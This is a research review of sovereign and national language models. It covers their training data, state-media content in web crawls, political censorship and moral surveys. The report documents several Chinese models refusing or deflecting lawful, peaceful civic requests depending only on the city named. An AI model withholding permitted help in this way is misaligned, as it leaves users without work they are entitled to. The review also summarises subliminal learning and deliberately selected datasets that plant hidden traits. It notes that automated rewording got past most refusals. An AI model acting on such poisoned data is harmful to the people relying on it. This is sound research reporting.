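A student model can also pick up traits that its training data don't appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the required format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful behaviour transferred in the same way from a teacher model trained to write insecure code.

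The transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different models. For example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not give Qwen2.5-7B the same preference. Transfer did work between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers learned had started from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights w and the teacher has weights w + t, where t is the small change that gave the teacher its preference for owls. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately Jt, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJt. The dot product of this change with t is η|Jt|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, therefore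 moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was. If the two models started from different random weights, t has no particular meaning for the student, and the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues confirmed this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student with the same random starting weights as its teacher learned to classify more than half of the digits correctly, although it trained only on random-noise images and on teacher outputs unrelated to digits. A student with different starting weights did not learn to do this.

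A Korean model trained from scratch that learns from Qwen's answers may copy their visible errors, but it should be much less exposed to traits hidden in unrelated text. A national model that adapts Qwen's weights and also trains on text Qwen wrote lacks this protection. Upstage's twelve specialists probably share a starting point with the student they teach, so a hidden trait in one of them could pass to the final model.

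*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the original effect and traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different output. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. This suggests that the effect may often be weak in ordinary distillation, where data from many sources pass through several rounds of rewriting.

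*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows that different starting weights don't protect against every hidden effect. Its method uses a model to select examples from an existing preference dataset, so that training on the selection produces a chosen trait that no single example displays. The selection worked on models with different architectures. A model that a national developer trained from random weights could therefore still pick up a hidden trait from a foreign dataset if someone had selected the dataset's examples for that purpose.

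## What local data changes

Upstage pre-trained its first Solar Open model, one of South Korea's national models, on 19.7 trillion tokens. Only 1.1 trillion of these, or 5.6%, were general Korean text. General English made up 13 trillion, mathematics and code 3.7 trillion, Japanese and a mixture of other languages 0.8 trillion each, and specialist text on finance, medicine and law 0.4 trillion.

In a later stage, Upstage trained the model on another 1.15 trillion tokens, about half of them Korean, to strengthen its reasoning. This raised the Korean share to about 8%, or roughly 1.7 trillion of 20.9 trillion tokens. But about 80% of the text in the later stage was synthetic, so people wrote at most 0.23 trillion of its tokens across all languages.

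The second Solar Open is no more Korean than the first. More than 80% of Upstage's main pre-training mix for it is English, which leaves less than 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens for Korean and all other languages. Synthetic text makes up 60% of the mix. If it were spread evenly across languages, Korean and the other non-English languages would together have less than 0.8 trillion tokens of human-written text.

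Earlier Korean models used a much larger share of local data. Naver trained HyperCLOVA on a corpus of 562 billion tokens, nearly all of it Korean, according to *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021). For its successor, the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) gives a Korean share of about a third. The share has fallen mostly because the models have grown. Solar Open's 1.1 trillion Korean tokens are still about twice HyperCLOVA's whole corpus.

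### Languages and countries

The share of a model's training text that is in local languages can overstate how much of the text is local. About 40% of the first Apertus model's 15 trillion training tokens were non-English, taken mostly from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages in more than 1,800 languages. German, French and Italian account for 21% of the documents in FineWeb-2, but few of these pages are Swiss. When the Swiss AI Initiative searched a filtered version of the collection for websites with Swiss addresses, it found only 1.8 billion tokens.

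The team also gathered 4.5 billion tokens of Swiss court decisions and 0.6 billion of parliamentary records. With the Swiss websites, the collection came to about 6.8 billion tokens, equal to 0.045% of the pre-training total. The team left it out to keep pre-training as neutral as possible. Apertus therefore had no dedicated Swiss text in its pre-training, though some Swiss web pages presumably still reached it through FineWeb-2.

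Local data could matter for questions whose answers depend on the country. A tenant in Zurich who asks in German about notice periods needs an answer based on Swiss law, but most German web pages on the subject probably describe the law in Germany. A model that writes perfect German can therefore still give the tenant the rules for Germany.

Developers of Arabic and Indian models start with less text. FineWeb-2 has 428 million documents in German but only 58 million in Arabic, slightly fewer than in Czech. It has 21 million in Hindi, about the same as in Croatian, and 14 million in Bengali. Documents in the collection average roughly 660 words. If Hindi documents are about that long and each word takes two tokens, all the Hindi in FineWeb-2 comes to about 27 billion tokens. Sarvam AI trained its 105-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, so this would be 0.2% of the total. To make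 Hindi a tenth of the mix, a developer would need more than 40 times as much Hindi text, and would have to find more elsewhere, repeat existing text, translate from other languages or generate new text.

### Shared collections and exclusive text

Most of the training text for these models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit has built over many years. Raw crawls contain a lot of spam and repetition, so researchers publish filtered versions. FineWeb covers English, and FineWeb-2 and CulturaX cover many languages. HPLT, a European collection, adds crawls from the Internet Archive.

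National developers often combine several of these. The English web collections that the Swiss team used are all selections from Common Crawl, and they partly overlap. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025), on an early model from the Korean start-up Motif, lists DCLM, TxT360, FineWeb-2 and FineMath as sources, along with an in-house Korean corpus. OpenEuroLLM also used DCLM for Prelude. A false claim that many English websites repeat can therefore reach Swiss, Korean and pan-European models, even though they share no weights.

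Developers also share ideas about which pages are worth keeping. FineWeb-Edu consists of pages from FineWeb chosen by a program that scores them for educational value. The Swiss team used FineWeb-Edu and a version of DCLM filtered by the same program. Upstage built a similar program that rates pages by their suitability for schoolchildren, and in one phase kept only the top 35%. Such filters probably favour text that reads like a textbook over the forums and local notices where much everyday knowledge appears.

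Exclusive text is hard to find, but Naver had an unusual amount because it runs many of the websites that Koreans write on. About three quarters of HyperCLOVA's tokens came from blogs, online communities, comments and a question-and-answer site, drawn from both Naver's own services and outside sources. A foreign company could collect some of the public pages, but it would not have Naver's access to the rest.

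Swiss public records, such as court decisions and parliamentary debates, cover matters that get little attention in general web text. The team also compiled over 200 million tokens in the varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. It considered many other Swiss sources, but few met its standards for availability and licensing. It then published what it had collected, so Meta or Alibaba can train on the same text. Romansh speakers may get better service from every model as a result, but the records will not keep Swiss models different for long.

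Broadcast archives and newly recorded speech could add more, because these collections contain only web text, including broadcasters' websites. In FineWeb-2, editorially independent public broadcasters supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.4% of those in Scottish Gaelic. A national developer would gain little by collecting those pages again, but transcripts of old radio programmes might be new to every model.

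### Consent and copyright in Apertus

Apertus differs from most models in what its developers removed. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually apply the rules in force when the crawler visited, so a newspaper that objects today may still have ten years of articles in the data. The Swiss team applied the newer rules to the older pages:

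1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and took the top million English and the top million non-English ones.
2. It downloaded each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025, if the site was still online.
3. Where the file blocked AI crawlers, it deleted the blocked pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.
4. Where it found no file, it treated the text as available.

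This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The team also used only permissively licensed code, replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, and dropped the most toxic 5% of web pages in nine languages. It designed these rules partly to comply with the EU AI Act's data provisions.

The rules make Apertus's data systematically different from other models' data. Sites that refuse AI crawlers include many news publishers, whose reporting would help a model answer questions about recent local events. A model trained without those articles may answer fewer questions correctly, and that is a poor kind of diversity unless the missing pages were also a source of errors that models share.

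There may also be a political side effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) traced state media through FineWeb and FineWeb-2, counting both outlets that governments control and editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied about 40% of state media pages until mid-2016, about 60% from late 2016 to mid-2024, and 93% by mid-2025. The latest rise happened mainly because independent outlets had blocked crawlers while controlled ones mostly had not. If the number of controlled pages had stayed constant, the rise from 60% to 93% would mean that about nine in ten independent pages had disappeared.

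The 93% figure depends partly on classification. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, which count the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled. With 2022 labels, the final figure is 82%. Apertus applied the January 2025 refusals back to 2013, so its filter probably shifted the data from older years in the same direction. The effect on most answers should be slight, since state media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages by 2025, but it could be larger on subjects that state media cover heavily.

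### Exams from six countries

Chae and colleagues tested whether sovereign models are best at answering questions about their own countries. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages, with 100 to 227 questions per language, taken from naturalisation tests, school exams and similar sources. They asked every question five times and averaged the results. The scores describe models from 2024 or earlier.

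| Test | Home model | Home score (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Best sovereign model from elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | 67.9 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 90.5 |
| Korean | HyperCLOVA X | 71.7 | 87.6 | 57.2 |
| Thai | Typhoon (8B) | 45.8 | 72.7 | 63.9 |
| Norwegian | AI Sweden's Llama (8B) | 61.4 | 95.1 | 81.2 |

GPT-4o beat HyperCLOVA X on the Korean test by 15.87 percentage points. It lost to home models only on the Chinese test, where Qwen2-72B and the much smaller Qwen2-7B had the same score. The percentages in Chae and colleagues fit a small Chinese test of 109 questions, on which Qwen2-72B got four more right than GPT-4o. A different set of questions could easily have reversed this lead. But the percentages also fit a Korean test of 145 questions, on which HyperCLOVA X got 23 fewer right than GPT-4o, and that gap is too large to be explained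 by chance. Alibaba had also used the public benchmark behind the Chinese questions to evaluate Qwen2, so familiarity may have helped Qwen2.

Local data looks more useful in the last column. HyperCLOVA X scored about 14 points above Mistral-123B and 16 above Qwen2-72B on the Korean test, although both beat it on average over the six languages. It trailed Qwen2-72B by 14 points in English, 17 in Thai and 31 in Chinese, and was level with it in French. Its knowledge of Korea was clearly stronger than its general ability would suggest, as should be expected from training on a large share of Korean text.

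Local text did much less for the two small models adapted from Llama. Typhoon answered about three fewer Thai questions correctly than the Llama model it came from, and the Nordic model answered one fewer Norwegian question correctly. These differences are too small to show that adaptation hurt performance in the local language, but there is no sign that it helped. The Nordic model's score fell much more in Thai, from 47% to 22%, and in Korean, from 38% to 23%. Both of the lower scores are about what guessing among four options would give. Weaker post-training may explain part of the fall. Adaptation did make the Nordic model's failure profile different from Llama's, mainly by adding new failures.

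HyperCLOVA X is useful as a check on GPT-4o if it correctly answers questions that GPT-4o gets wrong, of which there were about 18 on the Korean test. It would have answered about 13 of those correctly if the two models' errors were independent, and none if it missed all the same questions. The published scores fit either case because they give only each model's total.

Native speakers' ratings were more mixed. Fifteen raters, two or three for most countries, scored anonymized answers from 1 to 5. On questions about Korean customs, GPT-4o scored 4.8 for fit with local norms and HyperCLOVA X scored 4.3. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperCLOVA X scored 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3. On Norwegian customs, the Nordic model scored 1.8 and GPT-4o scored 5. With so few raters, gaps smaller than the Norwegian one are weak evidence of a difference between the models.

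### A local lead in 2026

In a more recent test, from July 2026, Upstage compared the national model Solar Open 2 with five other models on nine Korean benchmarks covering general knowledge, culture, mathematics, law, finance, medicine and office work. Solar Open 2 had the highest average score.

| Korean benchmark | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
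| CLIcK (language and culture) | 90.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 53.5 |
| HAE-RAE (language and culture) | 73.8 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 38.5 |
| KBL (law) | 75.5 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| KorMedMCQA (medicine) | 93.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 87.0 |
| Ko-GDPval (office work) | 86.8 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 68.3 |
| Average of all nine | 85.4 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 69.6 |

Upstage ran the tests itself and wrote three of the nine, including the office test on which Solar Open 2 beat GPT-5.4 mini by 27 points. On the six public benchmarks alone, Solar Open 2 averages 83.9, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 83.6 and GPT-5.4 mini 83.0. The rivals are all either open models of similar size or American companies' cheaper, faster models, so the result shows that a national model can match foreign models of its own class at home, but not how it compares with the strongest ones.

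CLIcK was also the source of Chae and colleagues' Korean questions. On the full benchmark, an open Chinese model and a small American one now come within two points of a Korean national model. Foreign models apparently now have most of the knowledge such a test covers, so its scores no longer show much about what Korean data add.

The difference between the models was clearer in conversation. In a blind comparison of 835 Korean exchanges, evaluators preferred Solar Open 2 in 44% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 27%, and rated the rest as ties. Solar Open 2 won decisively in 21% and lost decisively in 8.5%, where "decisively" means that the losing answer contained a factual error or was garbled. The widest margins were in alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage argues that the right answer in these areas depends on the country. Its example is a model that writes fluent Korean but judges a disputed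 Korean issue from a foreign point of view.

Two models with nearly equal exam scores can therefore differ in conversation. The conversation results are better evidence of a useful difference than the half-point benchmark lead, although they come from the company that made the winning model. They also don't isolate the effect of Korean pre-training text, because Upstage chose its post-training data and goals for Korean users as well.

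Some of the improvement on Korean tests came from data that are not specifically Korean. Upstage trained two versions of a small model on 300 billion tokens each, one with the old data recipe and one with the new. The version trained on the new recipe, which is more than 80% English, did better on every group of benchmarks, and one of its largest gains was in Korean mathematics. Solar Open 2's gains over its predecessor partly follow this pattern. It gained 18 points on a Korean mathematics test and only 0.5 on HAE-RAE, but nearly 12 on CLIcK.

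This makes commercial sense, because general skills learned in English carry over to Korean. But if a Korean model learns mathematics from the same English pages as an American one, it may also learn the same mistakes. Training on local text is more likely to make its errors differ from the American model's on questions about Korea than on a tax calculation or a drug dose.

### Foreign assumptions in local languages

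Text in a local language can contain foreign assumptions. In 2024, Naous and colleagues found Western bias in models trained only on Arabic. One plausible reason is that Arabic websites carry translated news, film reviews and advertisements for foreign brands, so a model trained only on Arabic can still learn a good deal about American life. The models they tested are older than any current Arabic model.

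Chae and colleagues cite two other early studies with similar results. Havaldar and colleagues found in 2023 that training on many languages does not reliably reduce bias. CLIcK found in 2024 that neither a larger model nor extra Korean text necessarily improved knowledge of Korea. Upstage's conversation test suggests that a current developer can do better, at least against one rival.

The way a model processes language internally may also introduce foreign assumptions. Following earlier research, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes English as an "internal pivot language" in models trained mostly on English. A researcher can look for a pivot by decoding a middle layer's output as if it came from the last layer. If a model reads and answers in Korean but its middle layers decode to English words, it is handling the content in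 an English-like form in between.

An English pivot would help explain why mathematics learned in English improves answers in Korean. It could also carry English-language misconceptions into every other language the model writes. Adding a little Korean text might then change the wording of the model's answers more than their content.

However, at least some of what a model learns in one language stays mostly in that language. Waight and colleagues gave a Llama model extra training on Chinese text, which made its answers more favourable to China's government. The shift was largest in Chinese, smaller in Japanese and Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese, and smallest in less closely related languages. If all languages passed through one common representation, the answers should have shifted equally in each.

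Training from scratch on balanced data might weaken the pivot, but few national models are trained on such data. Solar Open 2's training data is more than 80% English. Apertus comes closer to balance, although its non-English 40% is divided among more than 1,800 languages. Apertus would suit a study of this question because the Swiss team has published its training data recipe and copies of the model saved throughout training. A researcher could compare its middle layers with those of a mainly English model and see when, if ever, the English-like stage appears.

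### State media in everyone's data

State media make up a larger share of the web in some languages than in others. Li and colleagues compared the web addresses of pages in FineWeb-2 with those of outlets in a database that rates government control of media.

| Language | Pages from state media (%) | Share of those from controlled outlets (%) | Pages from controlled outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
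| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |
| Kazakh | 5.3 | 68.0 | 3.6 |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |

For small languages, one or a few governments can supply a substantial part of the text that every developer uses. Apertus is exposed to this despite its careful filtering, because the Swiss team selected pages for quality only in the 20 languages with the most text. It sampled the others at random, which would leave the state share in Uyghur or Khmer about the same. A national developer who adds more local-language text may add more text from the same outlets. More than 4% of Arabic web pages in FineWeb-2 come from controlled media, so a larger share of Arabic in the training data does not by itself make a model's view of Arab politics more independent.

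Counting web addresses misses text copied to other sites. Waight and colleagues instead searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for long passages shared with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts, or with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%.

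Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, and readers and filters are less likely to recognise the rest. Twelve per cent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, the same share of Chinese pages that Li and colleagues traced to state media by web address. The two studies used different collections and lists, so the agreement may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that a filter based on web addresses would miss most of the scripted text.

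If the same rate held in FineWeb-2, its 578 million Chinese documents would include about 9.5 million with state-scripted passages. That is nearly half the number of Hindi documents in the collection.

To find out whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an American model trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, when asked in Chinese about China's government, the first copy gave a more favourable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. The other two copies' answers also became more favourable, but less so.

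The answers changed in substance. The original model and the copy trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democratic country.

The link to commercial models is less direct, because their training data are secret. Waight and colleagues gave several of them the first ten words of phrases typical of the state material. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly. This was at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web, which suggests that the state material was in their training data. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who saw both answers in the same language without labels, judged the one originally in Chinese more favourable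 to the government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer originally in Chinese close to 50% of the time.

The effect was stronger in larger models. When a language model judged the answers, it rated the Chinese one as more favourable in 73% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o, and in 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. The researchers have since repeated this test and the phrase test on newer models, with the same results.

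Part of the gap between languages might exist because ordinary Chinese writing is more favourable to China than English writing is, for reasons unrelated to the state. A comparison of 37 countries makes state influence more likely as a general cause. Each country is home to most of the world's speakers of its main language, so its own media supply much of the text in that language. Models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but the difference was small or reversed where the press was freest. This evidence is correlational, but together with the training experiment it makes a strong case for state influence.

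A bias that began in one country's media can reach models made in California, Zurich or Seoul without their developers choosing it. Two models may share the bias if both were trained on Common Crawl, even if their developers used different starting weights and teacher models. Asking a second model in the same language may therefore give the same slanted answer, while asking the first model again in English might reveal the bias.

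Useful information can reach models by the same route. Waight and colleagues also examined childhood vaccination schedules, which differ between countries, and found signs that text from public health agencies influences models in a similar way, especially where one country dominates a language. A government that wants foreign models to give its citizens the right schedule may achieve more by publishing clear pages in the national language than by training its own model.

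Clean training data would not remove the problem entirely, because many models now search the web before they answer. Li and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes and gave them articles from different countries' state media. The answers moved towards the claims of whichever country had published the articles, and the effect was strongest for articles in English aimed at foreign readers.

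## Political limits and moral values by country of origin

Governments influence models through regulation as well as through the state media in training data. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, are especially explicit. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image.

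*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how China applies these rules to models. Before launch, a company whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The company must also use lawful training data and screen out illegal output or retrain the model to stop producing it. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had dropped questionable data sources and that two other companies had improved their filters for political content.

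Chinese and American models differ sharply on the subjects these rules cover. On general moral questions, they answer almost alike.

### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu compiled 145 questions from events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most of their nine models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

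Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were within the GPT range at about 8%.

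Chinese models might refuse more often than American models because they learned from censored text, or because their developers had fewer resources. Pan and Xu found some support for the first explanation, since both Chinese and American models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But this difference was much smaller than the gap between the two groups of models. Fewer resources should have hurt the Chinese models on every subject, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics.

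The timing is also consistent with regulation causing the refusals, since ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one from before the Measures took effect. But one model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown a causal link.

### One request about different countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests on 18 policy subjects, such as pension reform and rules for online speech. In each, an ordinary citizen wanted help with something lawful and peaceful, either for or against the government. Half the requests were about organising other people, for example in a petition drive, and half were about researching or writing alone. Versions of the same request differed only in the city, which was in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

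| Models, asked in English | Refusals about China (%) | Foreign democracy (%) | Invented place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for the same petition in Chinese cities, pointing the user to official channels instead. General caution can't explain this difference, because only the location changed. The experiment doesn't show whether regulation, training data or something else made the models sensitive to China.

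Whether a request involved organising people affected refusals more than its politics did. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors likewise left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. The models are less selective than those censors, and apparently refuse much criticism that they can distinguish from organising. When three of them were asked only to classify the requests, they correctly labelled 95% of the individual criticism as not involving organising.

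Comparisons between developers were far less stable. Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests, some of them political, such as manipulating an election. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider on the political requests than on the others. However, assigning the eight models to countries at random produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changed the observed difference from 18 points to −1. Estimates of how much more Chinese models refuse can therefore depend on which models researchers choose.

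The language of the request matters too. In English, the Chinese models' refusal rate was about 62 points higher for China than for a foreign country, but in Chinese the gap was only about 20 points. Part of the reason is that in Chinese the models often deflected instead of openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The Chinese results rest on preliminary coding by AI reviewers, but they suggest that counting only refusals would make these models look more open in Chinese than they are.

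### Political figures in six languages

Evidence from beyond China comes mainly from a dataset built at Ghent University. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then gave each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how positive the writer seemed about the person. This method avoids asking models directly for their opinions, which tends to produce inconsistent answers.

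American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups differed in language as well as origin, and language had a large separate effect. The main axis of disagreement, which accounted for 55% of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, and those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end.

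Some regional models were among the most extreme. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was a progressive outlier in French and Spanish. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative end. This is the best sign so far that a regional model can differ broadly from the dominant ones, not only on a few banned subjects.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because Teuken and Silma are small models, with 7 billion and 9 billion weights. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) reused the dataset to study refusals but dropped the smallest models, including Teuken, Silma and Jais, because small models often invent facts or fail to recognise a person. Buyl and colleagues checked the descriptions against Wikipedia, which should have removed the worst of these errors. Larger models from Germany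 and the Gulf would provide a better test.

Noels and colleagues kept 14 models and about 156,000 descriptions of people in their analysis, and 3.3% of the descriptions were refusals. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when prompted in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused to describe Chinese figures more often than other figures. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, so home bias in refusals is not limited to models from authoritarian states.

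Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures, but it often left out information about them. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model did not mention a crime or an achievement that at least 80% of the models had mentioned. This standard works poorly for China because enough models mentioned the same crime for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures, and most of the models used to set the standard were Western.

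### Where the limits sit

A developer can put a political limit in the training data, in the weights through post-training, or in the online service that runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves avoids only the limits in the online service.

| Place | Usual sign | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Missing or one-sided facts, often worse in one language | Stays until someone trains the model on other text |
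| Post-training | Refusals in varying words | Stays, but the new owner can train it away |
| Online service | An error, a fixed message or an answer that disappears | Stays behind with the service |

Training data can limit what a model will discuss even when its developers did not intend it. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ahmed and Knockel found that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when users write in simplified characters, the standard on the mainland. The models did not do this when users wrote in traditional characters, which are common in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Both scripts write the same language, so the most likely cause is a difference between the training texts in each script.

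Limits in the service are easier to observe. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues intercepted the data passing between a browser and five Chinese chatbots (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They asked 80 sensitive questions in three written forms, five times each, and counted the questions that a service blocked at least once.

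| Service | English (%) | Simplified Chinese (%) | Traditional Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74 | 76 | 83 |
| Kimi | 46 | 49 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| Qwen | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Doubao | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Some blocks stopped the question before it reached the model, while others removed an answer the model had already written. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model named Xi Jinping and described his position. The service then replaced the answer with a warning about content security. Anyone running the same weights on their own machine would not have this filter.

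The study counted only blocks by the service, not refusals that the model wrote itself, so Doubao's low figures don't mean it is open on political topics. In Liu and colleagues' later test, Doubao was the only Chinese model that sometimes refused even to classify requests, and it refused to classify 85% of those about organising people in China.

Political limits trained into a model's weights remain when the model is downloaded. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026), the freely available Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, also refused more often about China than about other countries, by 14.6 points on average. If Llama treated all countries alike, Qwen's gap would be about 29 points, less than half that of the four larger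 Chinese models. Those four ran on company services, and the researchers counted blocks by a service as refusals. Some of the larger models' 86% refusal rate may therefore disappear after a download, although the small Qwen is also an older model, which may explain part of the difference.

Distillation can also pass on political limits. *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports research in which a model that learned only from the answers of a Chinese model picked up part of the Chinese model's silence on sensitive subjects.

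Developers can fairly easily tune a model to refuse less, as Sakana did with Kimi K2.6. Even without such tuning, Liu and colleagues' automated search for alternative wordings got past 75% of the Chinese models' refusals in English, though it could make 64 attempts per request, which few ordinary users would do. But rewording a request can't extract a fact that the model never learned. A country that adapts a Chinese model should therefore worry more about gaps in the model's knowledge than about its refusals, which are easier to notice and remove.

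### Two moral surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models with two surveys that psychologists and sociologists use with people. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism are justifiable. Each model answered each survey 20 times in every condition. The human answers came from about 1,000 people for the first survey and 5,200 for the second, split fairly evenly between China and the United States.

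The researchers first adjusted for people and models that give high or low ratings to everything. They then measured the similarity between each model's pattern of ratings and each person's, on a scale from −1 to 1. They fitted

similarity = a + b × nationality + c × origin + d × nationality × origin

where nationality is +0.5 for a Chinese respondent and −0.5 for an American one, and origin uses the same values for the model. If all models resemble Americans more, b is negative. If Chinese models resemble Chinese people more than American models do, d is positive.

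On the World Values Survey, models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people, by 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones (b = −0.30, d = 0.03). On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, every model again resembled Americans more, and origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

Chinese and American models both rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones. Care, meaning concern about harming others, contributed most to the nationality gap on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Models and Americans rated it highly, while Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. Removing the care statements reduced the gap by about a third.

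Switching the language or assigning a nationality changed the answers only slightly. On the World Values Survey, asking in a respondent's language raised a model's similarity to that respondent by 0.042, and assigning the model the respondent's nationality raised it by 0.038. Models from the respondent's country were only 0.008 more similar to the respondent than other models were.

The study's main comparison covers only eight Chinese and seven American models, because five others refused to answer some of the World Values questions. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire also measures national differences poorly, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The models' answers were closer to Americans' by a much wider margin, but the World Values result is still more reliable. A model's survey answers also may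 not predict what it will tell someone who needs help.

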